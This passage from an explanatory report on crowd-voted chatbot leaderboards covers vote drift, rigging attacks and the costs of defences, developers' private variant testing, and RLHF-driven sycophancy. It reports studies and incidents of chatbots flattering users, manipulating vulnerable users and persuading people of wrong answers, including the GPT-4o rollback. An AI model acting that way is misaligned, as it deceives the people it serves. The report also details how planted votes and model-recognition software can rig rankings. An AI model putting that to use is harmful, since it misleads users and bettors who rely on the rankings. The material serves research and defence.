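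### Using frozen pairs to correct the drift

Chen and colleagues also tested a way to remove the drift from absolute verdicts. For each of 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more, they set aside every pair that included the model. They used the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how much harsher voters had become by each month and subtracted that amount from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.

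Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of one model's battles in January and 22% in May. If the share on other frozen pairs rises by six points over the same period, the corrected figure for May is 16%, which leaves only one point of the apparent decline to explain by something specific to that model's battles.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

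The correction removes anything that affects all frozen pairs equally, including a general shift towards harder questions or a change to the website. Its success shows that the drift was common to the models, but does not prove that voters caused it. The cause matters little to an operator who wants to know whether a particular model has declined. A stricter version would also hold the prompts fixed, by showing voters the same saved questions and answers at intervals.

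If people now need more from a chatbot, the uncorrected figure better measures how satisfied they are, so an operator may not always want to subtract the drift. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected figures. Either way, a "both are bad" vote needs a date, including when a developer reuses it to train a model. The log ends in August 2024, so how fast standards have risen since then is unknown.

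## Deliberate vote manipulation

Careless votes partly cancel out because they don't all favour the same model. Someone who wants a particular model to win can make every vote favour it, so a few planted votes can move a rating more than many careless ones.

### Who gains from false votes

AI developers have the most obvious motive to manipulate votes. Arena rankings affect a company's publicity and funding, as well as which models people choose, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Developers also know their own models well enough to recognise their answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore think it is far easier for a company to promote its own model than to push a rival down (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025).

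A company's fans may also want its chatbot to win, but they gain only satisfaction. People who vote for rewards, as on Yupp, want to finish quickly and have no reason to care which chatbot wins, so their votes are more like random clicks.

Bettors can profit from a ranking without any connection to an AI company. The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, both run monthly markets on who will lead Arena's text ranking. Figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million of trading on Polymarket's monthly markets from August 2025 to October 2026, and $12 million on Kalshi's. These totals count every trade, so a manipulator could have won only a fraction of them. Polymarket's monthly volume also fell from $36 million in December 2025 to $4 million in October 2026.

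For December 2026, both markets will use the ranking without style control. Each Kalshi contract names a model and settles on the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on December 31, while each Polymarket contract names a company and settles at noon. Kalshi first compares models by "Rank (UB)", the best place compatible with a model's confidence interval. If several models tie for first, the one with the highest score wins, so the payout can depend on a score difference small enough to be noise.

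The contract terms in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* exclude any later revision of the ranking, so bets would stand even if Arena discovered and removed planted votes the next day. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a security vendor's blog post, describes a similar case in music. In June 2026, a burst of artificial streams briefly put a song at the top of Spotify's daily US chart. Kalshi settled its market on that chart before Spotify removed more than 500,000 streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has shown that bettors were responsible for the streams.

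Castle also gives an example of a campaign that raises a bet's chance of winning from 20% to 70%. At 20 cents each, 25,000 contracts that pay $1 if the bet wins would cost $5,000. The campaign would raise their expected payout from $5,000 to $17,500, leaving $12,500 for the campaign's costs and any profit, if such a large purchase didn't push up the price. Kalshi's terms set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per model for each trader.

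Some contracts bar insiders from trading. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena* excludes employees of the organisation that publishes the ranking and anyone with important non-public information about it. It's less clear whether an outsider's own plan to vote dishonestly would count as such information.

No one has proven that a bettor or developer rigged Arena's ranking. One bettor claimed in an anonymous forum post to have done so, and commenters estimated the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. The site's operators replied that they had protections against such attacks and that attackers might not notice when their votes were filtered out. Neither side published evidence that outsiders could check. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said in a note to Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is weak evidence that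 none had happened, because successful fraud would be hard to notice.

### How blind voting protects the ranking

Hiding the models' names is the main protection against planted votes, since people can't vote for a favourite they can't identify. The protection fails if they can recognise a model from its answer.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues trained software to recognise 22 models from their writing, and it was right more than 95% of the time for most of them. But they tested it on sets in which half the answers came from the target model. In an arena with 129 models that all appear equally often, a given model takes part in only about one battle in 65, or about 155 in 10,000. Software with a 5% error rate per battle would recognise the target in 147 of those 155 battles but wrongly report it in about 490 others, so more than three-quarters of the attacker's votes would go to some other model.

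An attacker who does recognise the target has a predictable effect. Suppose the model would honestly win a proportion p of its decisive votes, and a share r of the votes in its battles are planted. Its observed win rate becomes

(1 − r) × p + r

If a chatbot wins 50% of honest votes, and 10% of all votes in its matchups come from manipulators who always pick it, its win rate rises to 55%, which adds about 35 rating points. If that 10% were random votes instead, its win rate would stay at 50%.

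On November 24, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led another Google model, Argon, by 11 points in the ranking that DeFi Rate reported. To close that gap, planted votes would have had to make up 3 to 4% of the votes in Argon's battles, or between 300 and 450 false votes if Argon had 10,000 genuine ones. A bettor on Polymarket would have gained nothing from the two models swapping places, because Google would have won either way. Someone betting on Anthropic would have had to lift a Claude model past three Google models.

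### Why votes on other models matter

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for the target model to appear. The Bradley-Terry model calculates all the ratings together, so a vote on any pair of models can affect the target's rank.

The simplest way to manipulate a ranking is to lower a rival's rating. Suppose models T and B have never been compared directly, but each has been in 100 battles against C. B won 60 and T won 58, so B leads T by 14 points. Four false votes for C over B would change B's record to 60 wins and 44 losses, which would lower B's rating enough to put T ahead by 2 points.

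False votes can also move T ahead of B when neither model takes part in the battles. Suppose T has won 60 of 100 battles against C, B has won 60 of 100 against D, and C and D have split their 100 battles evenly, so T and B have equal ratings. Ten false votes for C against D would put C 32 points ahead of D. T would also move 32 points ahead of B, because its record against C would now count as success against a stronger opponent. In a real arena, each model has many more battles and opponents, so ten votes would have a far smaller effect.

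### What simulated attacks achieved

Min and colleagues tested both approaches on about 1.7 million past Arena votes covering 129 models. In the most favourable version, the attacker knew which models were in each battle and cast 20,000 votes, just over 1% of the total. The six target models started in about 92nd place on average. Voting only in the target's own battles raised it about four places on average, while also using votes in other battles to help the target raised it about ten.

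The second approach still raised the target five or six places when the target never appeared in the attacker's battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes to the planted ones did little to offset the manipulation, and the target still gained eight to ten places.

Min and colleagues emphasise that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, but the ten-place gains required 20,000 votes. All six target models were well below the top of the table. In a more realistic test with 25 models, which the software sometimes misidentified, the stronger method raised four targets by between two and nine places.

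Huang, Nasr and colleagues also studied the top of the leaderboard, again using about 1.7 million votes, but their attacker voted only after apparently recognising the target model. The table shows how many false votes and prompts some of the changes in rank required.

| Model | Move | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
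| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The number of prompts reflects the attacker's work better than the number of votes, because the attacker had to keep asking questions until the target appeared. There is about one vote for every 65 prompts, which is how often the target would appear. The vote counts therefore seem to leave out votes an attacker would cast after mistaking another model for the target.

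Zhao and colleagues tested planted votes on the same set of 55,000 votes they had used to test random ones. They assumed that an attacker had cast 10% of the votes to promote one model, and did this separately for three models. Llama-2-7B rose from 21st to 17th, Mistral-7B from 36th to 29th and Llama-2-13B from 39th to 28th. Random votes at the same rate had not produced a consistent rise. With 1% planted votes, the results were mixed, and Llama-2-7B fell two places.

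The newest simulations, by Fleisig and colleagues, used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 votes raised one model by 20 places, the largest gain. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move up.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed to move a model in the ranking grows roughly in proportion to the size of the arena. If 2% of the votes were still enough to move a model slightly, it would take about 184,000 false votes on Arena's text ranking, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026. But a new model's rating may rest on only a few thousand votes, so this figure overstates how many false votes it would take to move one.

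### Cheating with honest votes

A manipulator can also promote a model while voting honestly, by asking many questions of a kind the model answers unusually well. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by finding the language in which each model ranked highest and adding up to 10,000 copies of past battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th when they added battles in Hungarian.

This probably exaggerates what a real campaign could achieve. A language needed only 20 battles to qualify, so a model might have looked good in one by luck. Copying those battles thousands of times would have repeated the lucky result, whereas new questions would have given the other models a chance to do better. Still, the method doesn't require recognizing the models, and a check for dishonest votes wouldn't catch it.

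The researchers also simulated adding copies of a model that the target usually beats but its rivals don't. Ten copies raised one target by 15 places, though most gains were between one and seven. An ordinary voter couldn't do this, because it would require control over which models enter the arena.

### What researchers tried on the live site

Almost all the evidence about vote rigging comes from simulations, because researchers didn't want to corrupt the real ranking, but Zhao and colleagues ran one small test on the live site. On October 13, 2024, their program sent 100 prompts to Chatbot Arena and voted on the answers each time. The site's bot checks didn't stop it. The program cast only "tie" votes to limit the effect on the ranking.

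The test shows that it was possible to submit automated votes at the time, but not that they counted, because Arena could have removed them later. Sending 45,000 prompts might also attract more attention than casting 100 votes. A fifth of the answers came from two versions of Yi-Lightning, which its developer released two days later. New models can therefore appear far more often than one battle in 65, so an attack around a launch would need far fewer prompts.

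Min and colleagues collected 360 answers from three models through the real site. Their software correctly identified the model behind 328 of them, or 91%. It identified 89% on new questions and 93% on questions used to train it. They didn't use the software to vote on the live ranking, and neither did anyone else in these studies.

### What the defences cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues, whose co-authors include Arena's founders Angelopoulos and Chiang, treat security as a matter of price. They add up the costs of an attack as

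(number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of prompts × cost per prompt) + cost of the recognition software

Attacking a site with no defences would take only one account, with prompts costing almost nothing and software about $440, which is little compared with the $12,500 in the betting example. Arena always had some defences, so $440 is the cost of attacking a hypothetical site.

Logins and vote limits make the first term larger. If each account could send 50 prompts, the 45,000 prompts needed to move Gemini from second to first would take 900 accounts. But a login may deter people who want a quick anonymous chat, or change what they are willing to ask. The remaining voters would probably be more committed on average, so a defence against fraud could make self-selection worse. None of these studies measured how many honest voters a login would drive away.

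Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest setting the limit at, for example, the median number of prompts per user, which would interrupt about half of ordinary users. Limits based on network addresses, which Arena used in 2024, can also affect people who share a connection at a university or office.

CAPTCHAs, the small tests websites use to block bots, raise the cost of each prompt or vote, but they also take up honest visitors' time. Ignoring repeated prompts could force an attacker to prepare the software for each new question. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.20 a prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts, though Min and colleagues' results on new questions suggest that the true cost could be much lower. Ignoring repeated prompts would also penalise people who honestly ask the same test question in several battles.

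Anomaly detection flags voters whose votes differ from the crowd's. It catches crude attacks, but both research teams found that an attacker who partly imitates ordinary voters is much harder to detect. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, this imitation lowered the detection rate to 20% but reduced the attack's gain by less than 15%.

Arena could publish slightly altered scores to make it harder for attackers to imitate genuine voters. Attackers who based their votes on the public ranking would reproduce its errors and reveal themselves. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that larger alterations caught more attackers but also put more models in the wrong order in the public ranking.

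Min and colleagues tried discarding votes against the favourite in battles it had at least a 70% chance of winning. This reduced the attack's gain from about ten places to six or seven, but the rule would also discard honest votes. If a model really wins 75% of its battles against another, discarding the other 25% would make it appear to win every time.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting, because attackers benefit from skipping those that don't involve their target. But honest visitors also skip comparisons, often because they are unsure, and forcing them to choose would produce careless votes. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest giving groups of prompts equal weight, which would stop someone from flooding the ranking with Hungarian questions. However, a small group would then have as much influence as a large one, so a few false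 votes in that group could do more damage.

Researchers told Chatbot Arena about these weaknesses in August and September 2024. The site already had bot protection, vote limits and checks for malicious users, and it discarded votes from conversations that revealed a model's name. It then worked with Huang, Nasr and colleagues on further defences, including CAPTCHAs and logins. In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues still knew of no leaderboard that protected against skewed prompts or strategically added models.

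No published study has measured how much an attack on today's Arena would cost. Even good defences can only make an attack more expensive, because a rich enough attacker could hire real people to vote, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede.

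## How developers tune models to the voters

A developer can raise its rating without planted votes by giving honest voters a chatbot they like better. It can try several versions on them and publish the favourite, or train the chatbot on their conversations and votes. Arena allows both, but either can carry the voters' tastes and mistakes into chatbots that millions of other people use.

### Testing versions in private

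Developers can test an unreleased model on Arena under a codename and receive its score privately. LMArena has said these tests help companies learn what to release. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 such tests by the spring of 2025, along with about 400 public models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few companies did most of this testing. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. The researchers collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the ranking for questions about images. These counts are approximate, because a chatbot can be wrong about its maker, and Meta's total is probably unusually high because it was about to release Llama 4.

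Rapid changes in first place also suggest that developers test several models at once. An experimental Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o took it on November 20, and a second experimental Gemini took it back a day later. A week is too short to develop a new model, so Google had probably been testing several.

Private tests also give developers data, because a company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. Testing more variants therefore brings in more prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena's test prompts and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34%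 of battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. These included 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of open ones. A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions people asked while it was active, which may no longer be typical. For example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

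The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of question to see how much early retirement could affect a ranking. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. Retiring D before the second kind became common changed the final order. The researchers invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that early retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted Arena's.

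### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the one with the highest rating. Each rating includes some random error. A single rating has only a 2.3% chance of being at least two standard errors too high, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 27 will be. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings is about two standard errors above the true value.

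When a model faces evenly matched opponents and receives n decisive votes, the standard error of its rating is about 347 / √n points. The table shows how much luck adds to the best score.

| Equally good variants | Expected excess in standard errors | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
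| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Cohere submitted the same model, Aya Vision 8B, to the live site under two names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. With margins of error of about 20 points, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer that published only the higher-scoring copy would have gained four places without improving the model.

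Real variants differ in how much voters like them, so choosing the top scorer selects for voters' preferences as well as luck. If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes, the highest score will be about 42 points above the variants' average. About 4 of those points are luck and would disappear in a fresh set of votes, while the other 38 reflect a real preference among Arena's voters.

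Cohere also submitted two versions of Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in its internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. That gap is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version. The scores can't show whether that version gave better answers or just more appealing ones.

### Arena's reply

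Arena disputed most of these criticisms. Both sides had a commercial stake in the argument.

| Issue | *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private tests | About 100 points from 10 variants, in a simulation | About 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive |
| Identical copies | Their scores differed | The difference was within the margin of error |
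| Access to private tests | Arena favoured a few companies under an unstated policy | Any developer could test, capacity permitting, under a policy public since March 2024 |
| Open models | They received a small share of the data | They made up 40.9% if the count included open-weight models |
| Frequency of appearance | Arena favoured proprietary models | Arena showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience |

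Arena has the better case on the effect of luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* drew its simulated variants from a range of abilities, and Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the arbitrary choice of range determines the result. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of only about 27.

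Arena's estimate of 11 points is plausible. With 50 equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, the highest score would exceed the variants' true score by an average of 14 points if every vote picked a winner, or about 12 if a third of battles ended without one. But Arena simulated identical submissions, so its estimate includes only luck and omits what a developer gains by finding the variant that voters like most.

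The disagreement about open models is mostly about definitions. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

The argument about access is harder to settle. Arena says that from January 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including vision models, which was two to three times as many as it tested for xAI or OpenAI. This is evidence against the claim that Arena shut out smaller companies. But Cohere's researchers say they learned only after contacting Arena in November 2024 that others were testing several variants, and even a policy open to everyone favours companies that know how to use it.

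The most important disagreement is about what private testing is for. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators argued that it is good if early tests and data help developers fit their models to what millions of people like. This is reasonable if voters prefer an answer because it is more useful. But if they prefer it because they missed a mistake, testing more variants helps the developer find the one whose mistakes people miss most often.

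### What Arena changed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* asked Arena to publish the score of every private variant permanently and to limit how many a company could test, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and withdraw them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a published model was the only candidate or the best of 27.

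Arena became more open about retired models. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of them from June 2025. In September 2025, Arena also introduced a rule that marks a model's score as preliminary if Arena tested the model anonymously before release, until the model has "enough fresh votes". It had first proposed a narrower rule, which applied only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel and only until the published model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

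How much luck this removes depends on whether the earlier votes still count, which the policy doesn't specify. If the best of 27 equally good variants is rated 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, a rating based only on 3,000 new votes would remove the whole error on average. Combining the old and new votes would leave it about 6 points too high.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions that visitors don't see. A developer could have used the prompt to request the style that voters like. The current policy no longer includes that permission.

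### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" that it had optimised for conversation. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that the score was above GPT-4o's and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and that testers soon noticed the public couldn't download the version that earned it.

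LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. That version ranked 32nd by April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder reported the interview in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, as LeCun was leaving Meta.

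The fall of about 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models had almost equal scores. It is unclear whether Meta chose the experimental version from its 27 private variants or trained it specially for Arena's voters. Either way, luck can't explain such a large fall. Tone may be part of the explanation, because LMArena found that adjusting for cheerfulness and emoji lowered the experimental version's rating.

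Arena's policy now requires developers who release a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If it differs, Arena removes the model from the ranking. This rule would have prevented the mismatch, but it also gives developers who want a high rank a reason to release the crowd-pleasing version to everyone.

### How training amplifies a small preference

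Preference data let developers train a chatbot towards the voters' tastes instead of just choosing among finished versions. They first use the data to build a reward model, a program that scores how much people would like an answer. It can use the same Bradley-Terry formula as Arena's ranking, with a score r for each answer instead of a strength for each chatbot:

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

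The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its original behaviour.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what this does to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In the ideal version of this training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

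old probability × e^(β × r)

where a larger β means that training pursues the reward harder.

Suppose users state a false belief, and the chatbot can either agree or correct them. Before training, it agrees 30% of the time. When people compare the two answers, they choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. The agreeable answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20.

| Strength of training (β) | Chatbot agrees with the false belief |
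|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

A slight preference among voters can thus produce a chatbot that agrees almost every time. If voters had chosen the correction 55% of the time, training with β at 10 would have reduced agreement to 5%. The result depends mostly on whether voters choose the correction more or less than half the time.

Random votes would do little to stop a chatbot from learning to agree with voters. If a fifth of the votes were random, the agreeable answer would win 54% of comparisons instead of 55%. With β at 10, the chatbot would still end up agreeing 68% of the time. Random votes would also shrink the rewards for accuracy and clarity, so a developer might respond by training harder.

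Real answers differ in many ways, so agreement alone doesn't determine the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that light training increases sycophancy if agreeable answers have a higher average reward than corrections. With harder training, a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can have the same effect, even if agreeable answers score lower on average. But training has little to amplify if the chatbot almost never agrees with a false belief to begin with.

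In experiments, researchers found that answers agreeing with a user's false belief often earned a different reward from answers correcting it, and that this difference changed the chatbots' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeable answers to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before RLHF. Developers would first have to identify which answers agree with a false belief, which they can't do from the votes alone.

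### Training on Arena's conversations

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much a developer could gain from Arena's data. The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They compared the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

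| Arena's share of the training examples | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while general knowledge fell slightly. The paper concludes that the gains are specific to Arena and don't make the model better overall.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so a 112% gain there doesn't mean a 112% gain with human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's ranking, so the model would probably have gained something with human voters too.

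The MMLU general knowledge scores are limited evidence about whether the training helped only with Arena's voters, because a chatbot could become much more helpful in conversation without answering more of the test's multiple-choice questions correctly. To find out, researchers would need people from outside Arena to ask the three models their own questions and judge the answers.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the votes themselves. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and didn't train a reward model. The gain may therefore come mostly from practice on the kinds of question that Arena's visitors ask. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer can therefore use past prompts to prepare a model for future voters without knowing how anyone voted.

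### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and started restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in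 check.

People who click these buttons are also volunteers, but they know which chatbot they are rating, and most are using it to get something done. They also rate each answer on its own instead of comparing two, so their ratings may become harsher as users' standards rise.

The tests before the release should have caught the problem. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company released it because of the positive results from users.

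That trial was poorly suited to finding this fault, because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well on the first two measures and perhaps on the third. OpenAI has since said that it will test models for sycophancy before release, and that concerns about a model's behaviour can block its release even when users rate it well.

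OpenAI's account doesn't prove that thumbs data caused the episode. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, and OpenAI says only that each "may have played a part". To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one change, and it reported no such comparison.

### Do people really prefer sycophancy?

Researchers had linked human feedback to sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

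In a 2024 experiment, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Average satisfaction could still be high in such a case. In another 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used real people, who had only a few minutes to check each answer. RLHF made the model more convincing but not more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers as correct rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming.

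More recent studies directly compare agreeable and less agreeable chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. Both results held whether people read about hypothetical situations or chatted live.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 participants. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. After three weeks of such conversations, participants were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. A vote at the end of a chat would have recorded the feeling of being understood but not the later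 drop in satisfaction.

The newest results suggest that people may dislike disagreement more than they like extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and they gave the baseline no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing the model to change its answers, the accuracy-first version got 81.9% of factual questions right, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

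Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions, and had another 198 use one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline, which was already fairly sycophantic. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly either.

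Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences. The discussion topics had no correct answers, so participants had little chance to see the benefit of the accurate version. Each person also used only one version, whereas an arena voter sees two answers side by side and may notice when one model gives in too easily.

Ratings from ordinary use suggest something similar. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found above-average ratings for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a conversation had actually distorted someone's values or actions, but they stayed above average when there were signs of distorted beliefs, perhaps because people who have come to believe something false don't know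 it. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

### What volunteers add

Most of this evidence isn't specific to volunteers. Naveed and Fain recruited paid participants through Prolific, and Wen and colleagues also hired their evaluators. So replacing arena voters with a paid panel wouldn't remove the preference for agreeable answers.

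Whether people judge their own conversation or someone else's may matter more than whether they are paid. A hired rater often compares answers to a stranger's question and follows written instructions, which can include checking the facts. An arena voter or ChatGPT user judges answers to their own question, so any flattery is aimed at them. If sycophancy works by making people feel understood, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, it should have less effect on someone reading another person's conversation. This is an inference, because the participants in these studies mostly judged their own conversations.

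Volunteers can also create a bias by choosing when to give feedback. Suppose ChatGPT users are pleased with 70% of corrections and 70% of flattering answers, and 4% of disappointed users click thumbs-down in either case. If 2% of pleased users click thumbs-up after a correction but 4% do after a flattering answer, 54% of the ratings for corrections will be positive, compared with 70% for flattering answers. A developer would conclude that users prefer flattery, although they are equally pleased with both. Hired raters who have to rate every answer wouldn't create this bias.

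An arena could measure the effect of judging one's own conversation by showing the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions, to the person who asked the question, another volunteer and a paid rater. A difference between the asker and the other volunteer would show the effect of having a personal stake, while a difference between the other volunteer and the paid rater would reflect pay and the kinds of people it attracts. If 60% of one group and 55% of another preferred the agreeable answer, the arena would need about 1,500 decisive votes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

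## Remedies from survey research

Survey researchers have long dealt with people who choose whether to take part, answer carelessly or misunderstand the question. They call the whole difference between a survey's result and the true figure "total survey error", and separate errors in who answers from errors in how they answer. *Better Surveys Better Data* (2026), a set of slides from APPAM, an American association of policy researchers, divides the second kind into questions that measure the wrong thing, inaccurate answers and mistakes in processing.

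When people see a battle in an arena and leave without voting, the rankings reflect only those who voted. Voting without reading the responses affects the answers themselves. Counting "both are bad" as half a win for each model is a decision about how to process the votes.

Arenas also have two problems that most surveys don't. Visitors write their own questions, so an arena samples questions as well as people. And developers train their models to win votes, which a better voting page can't prevent.

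| Distortion | Where it enters | Possible remedy | Evidence for the remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Who answers | Random panels, quotas, weighting | Weighted polls of Xbox players came within 0.6 points of an election result | Money, personal questions |
| Unusual mix of prompts | What people ask | Weighting by topic | Rankings differ by topic, but readers need different weights | Noisier scores |
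| Careless votes | How they answer | Attention checks, timing data, reminders | Reminders slowed down hasty survey respondents | Annoyance, less privacy |
| Errors that voters can't spot | How they answer | "Cannot judge" button, fact-checking | Few labellers used a "don't know" option when they had one | Fewer votes on hard questions |
| Liking for a style | How they answer | Style control, written reasons | Paid workers who gave reasons judged more reliably | Effort |
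| Rising standards | How they answer | Separate questions, frozen pairs | Splitting one screen into two changed people's labels | An extra click |
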